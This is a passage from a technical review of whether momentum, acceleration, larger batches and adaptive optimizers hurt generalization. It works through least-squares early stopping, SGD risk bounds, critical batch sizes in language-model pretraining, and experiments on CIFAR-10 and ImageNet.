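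Suppose there are 1,000 examples with σ² = 1. One strong direction has λ = 1 and a = 1, and 100 weak directions have λ = 0.001 and a = 0.5. At η = 1, gradient descent fits the strong direction in one step, and the test error falls from 1.025 to 0.026. The test error is lowest, at 0.021, when the weak directions reach f = 0.2, which takes 223 steps. After that, fitting the weak directions further adds more error from noise than it removes, and the test error rises towards 0.101.

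Nesterov's method reaches f = 0.2 after about 40 steps and has the same test error as gradient descent, 0.021. If it ran for 223 steps, as gradient descent does, it would fit nearly all the noise, and its test error would be about 0.10.

Pagliana and Rosasco (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, proved that accelerated methods can match gradient descent's bound on excess risk in fewer steps. Their result covers least squares with any number of parameters, even infinitely many. The accelerated methods are Nesterov's method and a version of heavy-ball momentum in which the learning rate and momentum coefficient change from step to step. After T steps on n training examples, the bound is of order 1/T + T/n for gradient descent and 1/T² + T²/n for the accelerated methods. It is smallest after about √n steps of gradient descent or n^(1/4) steps of an accelerated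 method. In both cases the excess risk is then of order 1/√n, which is the best possible.

Similar bounds hold for problems easier or harder than this basic case. The achievable accuracy changes with the problem, but the accelerated method still needs only about the square root of the number of steps that gradient descent needs.

In simulations with 100 training examples, repeated 50 times, the accelerated methods reached their lowest error sooner than gradient descent, but that error was no lower than gradient descent's. Pagliana and Rosasco saw the same on a real regression dataset with two types of model. They conclude that acceleration saves computation but should not be expected to improve accuracy in general.

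Gradient descent may have an advantage on very easy problems, where the signal lies almost entirely in strong directions. Pagliana and Rosasco left open how much Nesterov's method can benefit from this easiness. *Optimal-order convergence of Nesterov acceleration for linear ill-posed problems* (Kindermann, 2021) studies the same iteration on noisy systems of linear equations, with β = (t − 1)/(t + b) at step t. The method attains the best possible order of accuracy if b is large enough for the problem and the run stops at the right time. The usual values of b, 1 or 2, are too small for the easiest problems.

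Early stopping also resembles ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares gradient descent stopped at time t = ηT with ridge regression at penalty 1/t, in the limit of small steps. The error in gradient descent's estimated parameters is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, and at most 1.22 times when both are tuned optimally.

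For momentum, *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) matches time t = √η·T with a penalty of 2/t² and gives the corresponding factors as 1.54 and 1.035. But the match can't hold for every β. In directions where β is low for the curvature, momentum behaves like gradient descent at its effective learning rate, and the equivalent penalty falls only as 1/t.

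### Noisy gradients, direction by direction

The methods discussed so far use the whole training set at every step. *Risk Bounds of Accelerated SGD for Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies a form of Nesterov's method that uses one new example per step, on problems with far more parameters than examples. The final model is the average of the parameters over the last N steps. Like the accelerated SGD of Jain and colleagues, the method combines short steps of size η with long steps of size γ.

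Li and colleagues split the excess risk into bias, the remainder of the starting error, and variance, which comes mainly from label noise. In a direction with curvature λ, the accelerated method's variance is of order σ²·min(1/N, Nγ²λ²), compared with σ²·min(1/N, Nη²λ²) for SGD. Since γ is at least as large as η, momentum never reduces this bound. In steep directions, both methods reach the cap of 1/N. In flat directions, the accelerated method's variance can be (γ/η)² times as large.

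Momentum can reduce the bias, but only in some directions. In their experiments, the problem had 2,000 inputs, the curvature in direction i was 1/i², and the step sizes were η = 0.1 and γ ≈ 0.53. From their recursion, the average error shrinks by these factors per step:

| Direction | Curvature | SGD | Accelerated SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.99975 | 0.9992 |

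In direction 20, SGD needs about 2,770 steps to halve the error and the accelerated method about 870. The accelerated method is slower in direction 1, but both methods finish quickly there. For this pattern of curvatures, the bound on the total variance is about 2.2 (√5) times as large with acceleration, ignoring constants.

Li and colleagues then started runs at a distance of 10 from the best model, in one direction at a time. Accelerated SGD had lower excess risk than plain SGD when the starting error was in direction 20 and higher when it was in direction 1. The two were about equal in direction 2, as the table predicts. Momentum therefore leads to a better model when most of the remaining error is in flat directions and the label noise is small.

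They also proved that acceleration clearly helps on some problems. On these problems, the noise terms for the two methods have the same order, but the starting error falls by a factor of e every 78 steps with acceleration and every 250 steps without it.

With noisy gradients, stopping earlier doesn't automatically make up for the lost stability. In full-batch training, T accelerated steps are equivalent to T² ordinary steps in every flat direction, so the saving grows with the length of the run. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the saving in flat directions is a constant factor of about three. The 1/T² convergence rate doesn't carry over to noisy gradients either, as Lei and colleagues warn, so faster convergence may not offset an instability that grows as T².

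### Smooth losses that are not quadratic

For general smooth convex losses, stopping early may not make up for the stability that Nesterov's method loses. Attia and Koren showed that its uniform stability can deteriorate exponentially as training continues, so the stability guarantee becomes useless after a number of steps of order log n. By then, the bound on the optimization error is only of order 1/(log n)². Ignoring constants, that is about 0.005 for a million examples and 0.001 for a trillion, whereas 1/√n falls from 0.001 to 0.000001.

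*Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization* (Attia and Koren, 2022) shows that stopping earlier can make up for the lost stability if the method is modified. The modified method adds the penalty (p/2)|θ − θ₀|² to the training loss, which pulls the parameters towards their starting point θ₀. It runs Nesterov's method in short bursts until the parameters are very close to the minimum of the penalized loss, halves p, and repeats.

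The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, so swapping one example moves its minimum only a little, and the instability is of order 1/(pn). The penalty also raises the training loss by an amount of order p. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Nesterov's method needs about 1/√p steps to reach an optimization error of order p, and gradient descent needs about 1/p. In T steps, Nesterov's method can therefore lower p to about 1/T², which makes the instability about T²/n, while gradient descent can lower p only to about 1/T, which makes it about T/n. At the same accuracy, the two methods are about equally unstable, but Nesterov's method reaches that accuracy in fewer steps.

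The proof covers all smooth convex losses with bounded gradients, but it requires exact gradients and applies only to the modified method. The breast cancer experiment is a small piece of evidence that ordinary Nesterov momentum can come close to the same tradeoff on typical data.

### A narrower window in which to stop

The faster method leaves less room for error in choosing when to stop. In the case with a million examples, the total stays within twice its minimum from step 268 to step 3,732 under gradient descent, but only from step 17 to step 61 under Nesterov's method. Someone who measures validation error every 100 steps would find a good model with gradient descent, but with Nesterov's method the total would already be five times its minimum at the first measurement.

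Switching to momentum while keeping the same number of steps would be a mistake. After 1,000 steps, the total is 0.002 for gradient descent and 1.0 for Nesterov's method. Momentum could therefore appear to harm generalization in an experiment that fixes the number of steps, but make no difference in one that stops each run at its lowest validation error.

Chen and colleagues prove that the instability of both methods levels off at 4G²/(mn) if every example's loss is quadratic with a curvature of at least m. With κ = 10,000, gradient descent with η = 1/L reaches half of this limit after about 6,900 steps and Nesterov's method after 69. For G = D = 1, m = 0.0001 and a million examples, the limit is 0.04, compared with best early-stopping totals of 0.004 and 0.0057. Training to the end therefore gives both methods the same guarantee, which is seven to ten times worse than the guarantee for a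 well-timed stop.

Weight decay can make the choice of stopping time less important. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) examines gradient descent on ridge regression, including a simulation with 40 examples and 100 inputs. When the ridge penalty was weaker than the best value, stopping early gave about the same error as training to the end with the best penalty. Early stopping helps less when the penalty is too strong. With a well-chosen penalty, a run that continues past momentum's narrower stopping window still converges to a model close to the best, so the window matters less.

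## What the question becomes when every example is new

Developers usually pretrain language models on so much text that the model trains on each passage only once. In one-pass training, the loss on each new batch measures error on unseen data. Before the model trains on batch 5,000, its parameters depend only on the previous 4,999 batches, so it can't have memorized the new one.

When every example is new, the generalization gap almost disappears. The finished model may still do slightly better on its training examples than on new ones, because each example changed the parameters once, but with billions of examples, each one usually has little effect. So an optimizer that lowers the loss on incoming batches faster also lowers the error on new data from the same source faster.

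Momentum can still affect how much the model learns from a fixed amount of data. With D examples and batches of size B, training takes D/B steps. Training with larger batches finishes sooner if many processors share the work, but the model may learn less from the same examples. The critical batch size is the largest batch size that still reaches the lowest error attainable from the data. The 2016 conjecture then splits into the questions of whether momentum raises the critical batch size and whether it changes that lowest error.

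### A learning term and a noise term

Wang, Huang and colleagues answer both questions for linear regression with infinitely many directions, where the curvature of direction j falls as 1/j^q for some q above 1. A second exponent, s, describes how much of the target lies in flat directions. When s is smaller, more of the target lies in them and the problem is harder. The labels contain noise of variance σ², and η and β stay constant.

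After k steps of SGD, the excess risk is, up to constant factors,

(ηk)^(−s) + σ²η/B.

The first term is the part of the target SGD hasn't learned yet. After k steps, SGD has learned the directions with curvature above about 1/(ηk), and (ηk)^(−s) is the share of the target in the flatter directions. The second term is the steady error caused by label noise. In this model the gradient noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature λ, so each direction adds an error of order ηλσ²/B. The sum over directions is finite because q is above 1.

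Heavy-ball momentum has the same two terms with the effective learning rate α = η/(1 − β) in place of η, once the run is well past 1/(1 − β) steps. Let r = α/B be the effective learning rate per example. Since k = D/B, the excess risk becomes

(rD)^(−s) + σ²r.

B and β now matter only through r. With σ² = 1, the best r is of order D^(−s/(s+1)), which makes the two terms equal. For s = 0.3 and D = 2¹⁴ = 16,384 examples, the best r and the excess risk are both about 0.107, ignoring constants.

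### What heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum gain

Keeping r at 0.107 as the batch grows requires raising α in proportion. Without momentum, training diverges once α exceeds about 1, so the critical batch size is about 1/0.107, or 9. With larger batches, SGD takes too few steps to learn as much.

Heavy-ball momentum is stable for α up to about the smaller of B and 1/(1 − β). This allows r as high as 1 at any batch size, so stability is no longer the main obstacle. But momentum takes about 1/(1 − β) steps to settle, and the run has only D/B steps. At η = 1, α equals 1/(1 − β), so α can't exceed D/B. Setting rB equal to D/B gives the largest batch size, B = √(D/r), or about 390. At that batch size, heavy-ball momentum takes 42 steps to reach the excess risk that SGD reaches in about 1,800.

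Nesterov momentum can also lower the excess risk. On a quadratic, its look-ahead effectively replaces β with β(1 − ηλ), so noise fades sooner in steep directions. At η near 1, a steep direction adds at most about σ²/B to the error, however large α is. Only about α^(1/q) directions are steep enough to reach this cap, so for large α the whole noise term is about σ²α^(1/q)/B, compared with σ²α/B under heavy-ball momentum. This is also why Nesterov's excess loss was far below heavy-ball's in the earlier case with κ = 10,000.

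With q = 4, raising α from 1 to 190 multiplies Nesterov's noise term by only 3.7. Nesterov's best batch size in this example is about 86, which gives 190 steps, and α can then be about 190. The learning term is (190 × 190)^(−0.3), or 0.043, and the noise term is 3.7/86, also 0.043. The table gives the excess risk at the best settings for each batch size, ignoring constants.

| Batch size | Steps | SGD | Heavy-ball | Nesterov |
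|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 9 | 1,820 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 86 | 190 | 0.207 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| 390 | 42 | 0.326 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The batch sizes 9, 86 and 390 correspond to D^0.23, D^0.46 and D^0.62, so the differences between the methods grow with the amount of data. Below 9, all three methods learn equally well. Between 9 and 390, Nesterov momentum is best and SGD is worst. Above 390, heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum are equally good and beat SGD, but all three waste data.

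Wang, Huang and colleagues simulated this case with 4,096 directions and weaker label noise (σ = 0.1), averaging 50 runs per setting. As the batch grew, SGD got worse first, heavy-ball momentum stayed level for longer, and Nesterov momentum beat the best result of either before it got worse too. In separate runs with 2,000 to 128,000 examples, the error fell at close to the predicted rates as the number of examples increased.

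The constant learning rate probably puts SGD at a disadvantage. Suppose SGD used single examples with η near 1 and averaged its parameters over the second half of the run. By the variance formula of Li and colleagues, the noise term would be about D^(1/q)/D, or 0.0007, and the learning term would be D^(−0.3), or 0.054. Their sum is half of SGD's best result in the table and close to Nesterov's. Nesterov momentum might also gain from averaging, so it is unclear how large its lead would be under ordinary learning-rate schedules.

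### A test on ImageNet

Wang, Huang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with batches of 1 to 4,096 images. At each batch size they tuned the learning rate, and also β for the two momentum methods. They then compared the final loss on the 50,000 validation images.

SGD and heavy-ball momentum reached about the same best loss, but heavy-ball momentum still reached it at much larger batch sizes. With large batches, Nesterov momentum reached a lower loss than either. The regression theory predicts this order.

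The test supports the theory only qualitatively. Each run passed over the data three times, so two thirds of the updates used images the network had already seen. Wang, Huang and colleagues used one random seed and a constant learning rate, without warm-up or weight decay. Three passes are far fewer than the 90 in the ImageNet runs described earlier, so the results don't show which method would produce the best fully trained classifier.

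### Limits on heavy-ball momentum without label noise

If the labels contain no noise, the only question is how fast the starting error shrinks. *Compute Efficiency and Serial Runtime Tradeoffs for Stochastic Momentum Methods* (Morwani, Meterez and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on this speed for one-pass linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and they hold for every stable choice of η and β.

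Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the curvature of direction i is 1/i², so κ is 1,000,000. The table gives the order of the minimum number of steps that the limits allow for a fixed reduction in error. Accelerated SGD here means the method of Jain and colleagues and those derived from it, all of which add a separate weight on the current gradient.

| Batch size | SGD | Heavy-ball | Accelerated SGD |
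|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 32 | 1,000,000 | 31,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Heavy-ball momentum needs at least about a million examples in total, the same number SGD needs with a batch size of one. But it can process them in far fewer steps by using larger batches, as in the regression with label noise. In general, its critical batch size can be up to √κ times that of SGD, a factor of 1,000 here.

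Accelerated SGD needs only about 10,000 examples in total with single-example batches and 32,000 with batches of 32. It therefore learns more from the same data, but larger batches reduce this advantage. If the curvatures fall more slowly, accelerated SGD and heavy-ball momentum perform about equally well.

Morwani and colleagues proved that no settings can do better than these figures, but they did not prove that any settings achieve them. In simulations with 50,000 inputs, tuned runs followed the same pattern.

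### A memory that grows during training

At β = 0.9, momentum depends mostly on the last ten or so gradients, and with small batches it acts like a larger learning rate. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for a regression model with d parameters, noiseless targets and small batches of fixed size. The model's loss falls as a power of the number of steps until it reaches the lowest loss the model can achieve. A fixed β can improve the constants in this power law but not the exponents.

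Their alternative, DANA, lengthens the memory as training goes on. At step t it discards a fraction δ/(1 + t) of the accumulated gradients, where δ is a constant, so the memory always covers a fixed share of the run so far. Noise accumulates in such a long memory, and Nesterov's method with this schedule diverges when the gradients are noisy. DANA therefore multiplies the accumulated gradients by a damping factor (1 + t)^(−p).

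If the curvature of direction j is 1/j², the best p is 0.5. SGD then needs on the order of d² steps to reach the lowest loss, with or without ordinary momentum, and DANA needs on the order of d^(4/3). For d = 1,000, these are 1,000,000 and 10,000 steps, the same as the limits for heavy-ball momentum and accelerated SGD with single examples. The proof doesn't cover problems whose curvature falls more slowly than 1/j.

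Ferbach and colleagues then trained two-layer LSTMs, an older type of language model, on web text. The runs diverged when p was below 0.6. When p was between 0.6 and 0.9, the loss fell faster with increasing computation than it did with SGD. When p was 1 or above, the loss fell at the same rate as with SGD, and ordinary momentum again matched SGD too.

### Language models with very small batches

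These theories predict that ordinary momentum is unnecessary when batches are small enough. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tested plain SGD with batches of a single text sequence of 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model.

They first trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. They tuned SGD, Adam, Adafactor and Muon at each batch size. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adafactor is a variant of Adam that needs less memory and, in these runs, used no momentum. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that a few directions don't dominate it. All four had their lowest validation loss at the smallest batch size, where their losses were similar, and the differences between them grew with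 the batch size.

They then trained two larger models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | SGD without momentum, batch of 1, against AdamW, batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | slightly worse; both learning rates tuned |
| 1.3 billion | 10 billion | about equal; four learning rates tried for SGD, standard settings for AdamW |

AdamW is Adam with a different form of weight decay. The 1.3-billion-parameter result is less favourable to SGD than it looks, because tuning might have improved AdamW, as it did for the smaller model. Still, plain SGD came close to a standard optimizer on data that the model saw only once, so ordinary momentum is unlikely to provide a large benefit at this batch size.

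Marek and colleagues attribute the result to step length. With a fixed amount of data, small batches allow many short steps, which don't overshoot in steep directions, so there are no oscillations for momentum to damp.

Such small batches are impractical on large machines. Batches of one or two sequences reduced the hardware's useful output by roughly 30% to 70%. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which can mean millions of tokens on a large cluster.

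### Larger batches

In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens, varying momentum (none, or β of 0.9, 0.95 or 0.98) and batch size (64, 256 or 1,024 sequences) together. Momentum became crucial for both SGD and Adam as the batch grew. SGD with momentum matched Adam at the smallest batch size but fell behind at larger ones.

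In longer runs with β = 0.98 and a fixed number of tokens, SGD did steadily worse as the batch size grew from 8 sequences upwards. Srećković and colleagues estimated that its critical batch size is close to one sequence. Adam improved with larger batches up to a point. With a batch of 16 sequences, SGD with momentum outperformed Adam on a billion-parameter model.

This is a weak point for the theory, which predicts that heavy-ball momentum lets SGD use much larger batches. One possible reason is that 1 − β has to shrink as the batch grows, whereas β was fixed at 0.98 in the longer runs. Another is that curvature and gradient size differ between the layers of a language model in ways the regression model leaves out. In one test with large batches, updates with Adam's direction and SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, while updates with SGD's direction and Adam's length performed like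 SGD. If SGD's direction is poor because some parameters need much larger steps than others, momentum can't fix it.

*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) gives direct evidence that momentum helps with stability. In its experiments training a language model with batches of 32 sequences, SGD at a learning rate of 1 diverged without momentum but reached low training and validation losses with β = 0.9 or 0.95. Adam also reached lower losses with momentum than without it, and the best results came with larger learning rates. More momentum did not always help, because the largest learning rate at which Adam remained stable fell again as β approached 1.

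Some results seem to contradict the claim that momentum raises the critical batch size. In 2025, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* found that the critical batch size fell as β rose in a 320-million-parameter model trained with Muon. But it defined the critical batch size by the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach a target training loss, not by the best result from a fixed amount of data.

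Momentum may make smaller batches sufficient here by averaging gradients over several steps. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) derives a convergence guarantee for SGD in which momentum multiplies the required batch size by (1 − β)/(1 + β) and the number of steps by the inverse. At β = 0.9, batches can be 19 times smaller but training takes 19 times as many steps, so the total number of gradient evaluations doesn't change. This bound is for small learning rates and doesn't show whether momentum allows larger ones.

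### Longer memory and Muon at scale

In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) combined DANA's growing memory with Adam. The resulting method, ADANA, sets β to 1 − 8/(8 + t) at step t, which is 0.992 at step 1,000 and 0.99992 at step 100,000. They trained transformer language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter and in batches of 32 sequences.

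AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much computation as ADANA to reach the same validation loss, and ADANA's advantage grew with model size. Part of that advantage came from a weight decay that shrinks during training. Adding only this decay to AdamW improved it by about 10%, but it still needed more than 1.3 times as much computation as ADANA at the largest sizes. Versions with the long memory but no damping were unstable, as in the simpler model.

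The best damping exponent was about 0.85 with batches of 32, while 0.75 worked better with batches of 256. The lower value gives the accumulated gradients more weight. This fits the prediction that less noisy gradients allow stronger momentum, but the larger-batch tests were preliminary.

Because the training data were new at every step, the lower validation loss means that the model learned more from the same amount of text, and that faster training did not worsen its performance on unseen data.

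Evidence from much larger models is less informative about momentum. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active at a time) on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW on downstream tests at the ordinary batch size and kept improving as the batch grew, while AdamW did not. But both optimizers use momentum, so the difference probably comes from how they rescale the updates.

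### When examples repeat

The generalization gap returns once training reuses data. From the second pass on, the loss on a batch is no longer a test error, because the model has already learned from those examples. In Lei and colleagues' stability bound, the part that depends on the number of passes, T/n, then grows, and stopping time matters again.

Fine-tuning is the most common case in language modelling. Developers train a pretrained model further on a small dataset, often for several passes. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for five passes over a dataset of mathematics problems. With batches of one, replacing Adam with Adafactor kept performance good and used much less memory. Adafactor used no momentum, so momentum doesn't seem essential for this task, although the two optimizers also differ in how they estimate gradient sizes.

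The comparison doesn't show whether momentum widened the gap between training and test error. Wang, Malladi and colleagues came closer to testing this by fine-tuning models using SGD with and without momentum, and they found no detectable difference in test accuracy. Both studies used small batches or tuned learning rates separately, so neither rules out an effect when large batches and many passes over the data push momentum to effective learning rates that plain SGD can't use.

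## Does faster training harm generalization in neural networks?

The conjecture about momentum is part of a wider worry that whatever speeds up training makes models worse on new data. Researchers have tested this mostly with larger batches and with optimizers such as Adam, on tasks where training passes over the same examples many times. Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, proved bounds on the generalization gap of any model that SGD trains in few steps, and inferred that "the models that train the fastest also generalize the best". They suggested trying many settings and keeping the model that reaches a low training error soonest.

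This inference goes further than the theorems, which show that models trained quickly have a small generalization gap but not that models trained slowly have a large one. Hardt and colleagues listed whether slow training leads to a large gap among their open questions.

### Half the learning rate, half the gap

Hardt and colleagues experimented on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. For each dataset, they removed one random example from the training set, then made a copy of the set in which that example replaced another. They trained the same network on both sets with the same random seed. Every 100 steps they measured the distance between the two networks' parameters, and after every pass through the data they recorded the training and test errors.

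The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network with constant learning rates and, to keep the results easy to interpret, no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. Test error still fell below 20%. Halving the learning rate roughly halved the generalization gap in runs of both 20 and 60 epochs.

The measured distance between the two networks grew sublinearly with the number of steps, although the theory's bound on it grows exponentially in some of these cases. A larger distance usually came with a larger generalization gap, which supports using distance as a proxy for the gap. On ImageNet, the networks drifted apart much faster when the swapped example came at the start of each pass than when it came at the end. This fits the proof, which relies on the two runs being identical until they first draw that example.

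These results don't show that a smaller learning rate gives a better model, because the experiment partly compares longer and shorter versions of the same run. A network trained for 60 passes at half the learning rate has moved about as far as one trained for 30 passes at the full rate.

The least-squares example from the section on early stopping shows what can happen. It had 1,000 training examples, one strong direction and 100 weak ones. When training has covered a fraction f of the distance to the minimum in some direction, fitting the label noise there raises the test error by σ²f²/n and lowers the training error by σ²(2f − f²)/n. The gap in that direction is therefore 2σ²f/n, which grows with f whether or not the model is improving. For gradient descent, the totals are:

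| Steps | η | Gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.0224 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.0239 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.128 | 0.0444 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.0257 |

Halving the learning rate shrinks the gap by more than a third after both 100 and 1,000 steps. But it makes the model slightly worse on new data after 100 steps and much better after 1,000, so we can't tell from the gap alone whether the model improved.

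### Large batches

Larger batches are a common way to shorten training, and momentum saves the most steps when batches are large. So if large batches harm generalization, the training runs that momentum speeds up most would also be subject to that harm.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, reported such harm. They trained six networks using Adam, with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, and continued each run until the loss stopped improving. Both batch sizes led to training accuracies of at least 98%, but the large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six networks. Four of them are in the table:

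| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

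They measured sharpness as the largest percentage rise in training loss they could find within a small box around the solution, as a proxy for the largest curvature. They concluded that noisy small-batch gradients push the parameters out of sharp minima, whereas large batches settle in the sharp minima near the starting point.

Ordinary overfitting did not explain the difference. Test accuracy did not peak and then fall in the large-batch runs, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Training with small batches for the first few passes before switching to large ones did not help either.

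*Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) attributes the worse generalization of large-batch training to its smaller number of steps. One pass over CIFAR-10 takes about 390 steps with batches of 128 but only 12 with batches of 4,096. Hoffer et al. found that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of steps at every batch size, so a large-batch run with the same number of passes ends much closer to where it began.

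"Train longer, generalize better" (Hoffer et al., 2017) uses SGD with momentum and makes three changes to large-batch training, one after another. The first multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. The second computes batch normalization statistics on blocks of 128 images instead of the whole batch. The third trains for as many steps as the small-batch run. The table gives validation accuracy.

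| Training | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | VGG, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 92.83% | 92.30% | 73.70% |
| Batch of 4,096, same number of passes | 86.10% | 84.1% | 68.15% |
| With a larger learning rate | 89.30% | 88.6% | 69.05% |
| With block statistics as well | 90.50% | 91.50% | 71.20% |
| With the same number of steps as well | 93.07% | 93.03% | 73.57% |

The ResNet-44 lost 6.7 points with the number of passes fixed and gained 0.2 with the number of steps fixed. Long stretches of training at a high learning rate also improved accuracy, but the validation error did not visibly change until the learning rate dropped. Keskar and colleagues, who stopped training when the loss was flat, may therefore have stopped too early.

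The last row gives up the advantage of large batches, however, because with 32 times as many passes, the large-batch run takes as many steps as the small-batch one. The row above it is more useful for fast training, since VGG lost only 0.8 points while taking a thirty-second of the steps. Hoffer and colleagues also note that Goyal and colleagues soon obtained large speed-ups on ImageNet with large batches, using a similar recipe. The retuned runs of Shallue and colleagues, described earlier, support the same conclusion.

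### Training without any gradient noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images in every step. They compared this with SGD using batches of 128 and Nesterov momentum at β = 0.9, which reached 95.70% validation accuracy after 300 passes through the data, or 117,000 steps.

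| Full-batch training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings as the reference | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold, which acts like lowering the learning rate wherever the loss is steep. It reduced the spikes in the loss that occur when training is close to its stability limit.

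The penalty replaces the implicit one described in the section on the third view. Full-batch training mostly lacks that implicit penalty because its batches do not vary. Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks and added the squared gradient of each block to the loss. Adding the same penalty to the small-batch reference barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), presumably because SGD already applies a similar penalty implicitly.

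With clipping but no penalty, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, but its test error was about 6%, compared with 4% for SGD. Because the training losses were similar, this part of the large-batch deficit is a difference in generalization. The rest came from poor optimization, which longer and more stable training fixed. Neither part shows that faster training itself harms generalization, since adding a penalty closed the remaining gap without slowing the run.

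The result is no recipe for fast training, since it used ten times as many passes as the reference, though 39 times fewer steps.

Tuning mattered here as well, and it changed which method did better. Without data augmentation, the modified full-batch method reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its usual settings and 90.07% for SGD after retuning.

### Adaptive methods

Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad are adaptive methods, which rescale each parameter's update by the size of its past gradients. They often make faster progress early in training. Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the 2016 conjecture, also co-wrote the best-known warning about adaptive methods, *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017).

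They began with a classification problem that a linear model can solve perfectly. The label is 1 or −1, and the first input equals the label. Two other inputs always equal 1. Each training example also has private inputs, which are 1 for that example and 0 for every other. Examples labeled 1 have one private input, and examples labeled −1 have five.

Suppose 60 training examples have the label 1 and 40 have the label −1. Adaptive methods give every useful weight the same size, 1/4 here, because dividing by gradient size makes all the weights move at the same speed. The model fits the training set perfectly. But a new example has none of the private inputs the model learned from, so the model predicts (label + 2)/4, which is 0.75 or 0.25. Both are positive, so the model assigns the label 1 to every new example.

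SGD also fits the training set perfectly, but it puts a weight of about 0.98 on the first input and only 0.007 on each constant input. Its predictions for new examples are about 0.99 and −0.96, so it makes no mistakes. Heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum converge to the same solution as SGD, for the reason given earlier for linear regression. Rescaling the weights, not momentum, causes the harm in this example.

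Wilson and colleagues then trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10. They searched over initial learning rates and decay schedules for each method, left the other settings at their defaults, and gave every method the same number of passes through the training data. CIFAR-10 has no validation set, so they kept the settings with the lowest training loss. The best test error was 7.65 ± 0.14% for SGD and 9.60 ± 0.19% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The adaptive methods were ahead early on, but from about pass 50, SGD and heavy-ball momentum had lower test errors even though their training errors were still higher.

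In their experiments on parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into its grammatical parts, Adam reached its best validation score of 91.11 after six passes through the training data. SGD took 18 passes to reach that score and then improved to 91.24 at pass 31. Adam was therefore the better choice for anyone with time for only six passes, but training for 31 passes with SGD raised the score by 0.13 points.

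Wilson and colleagues also compared plain SGD to heavy-ball momentum, which is closer to the 2016 question. SGD did slightly better on both parsing tasks. They tuned the learning rate for both methods but kept β at 0.9, so the results don't show that momentum would still do worse if β were tuned too.

### What more tuning changed

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) traced the disagreement about adaptive methods to tuning. Adam divides the update by √v + ε, where v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a constant meant to prevent division by zero. Most people leave ε at 0.00000001. If ε is much larger than √v, the divisor is almost constant, and Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum, which becomes plain SGD at β = 0. An optimizer can't do worse than its special cases if every setting is tuned well enough.

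Choi and colleagues tested whether this holds with a realistic amount of tuning. When they ran Wilson and colleagues' code and tuned only the initial learning rate, RMSProp and Adam again had higher test errors. When they also tuned β and ε by random search, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. In their own training setup, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough to remove the difference.

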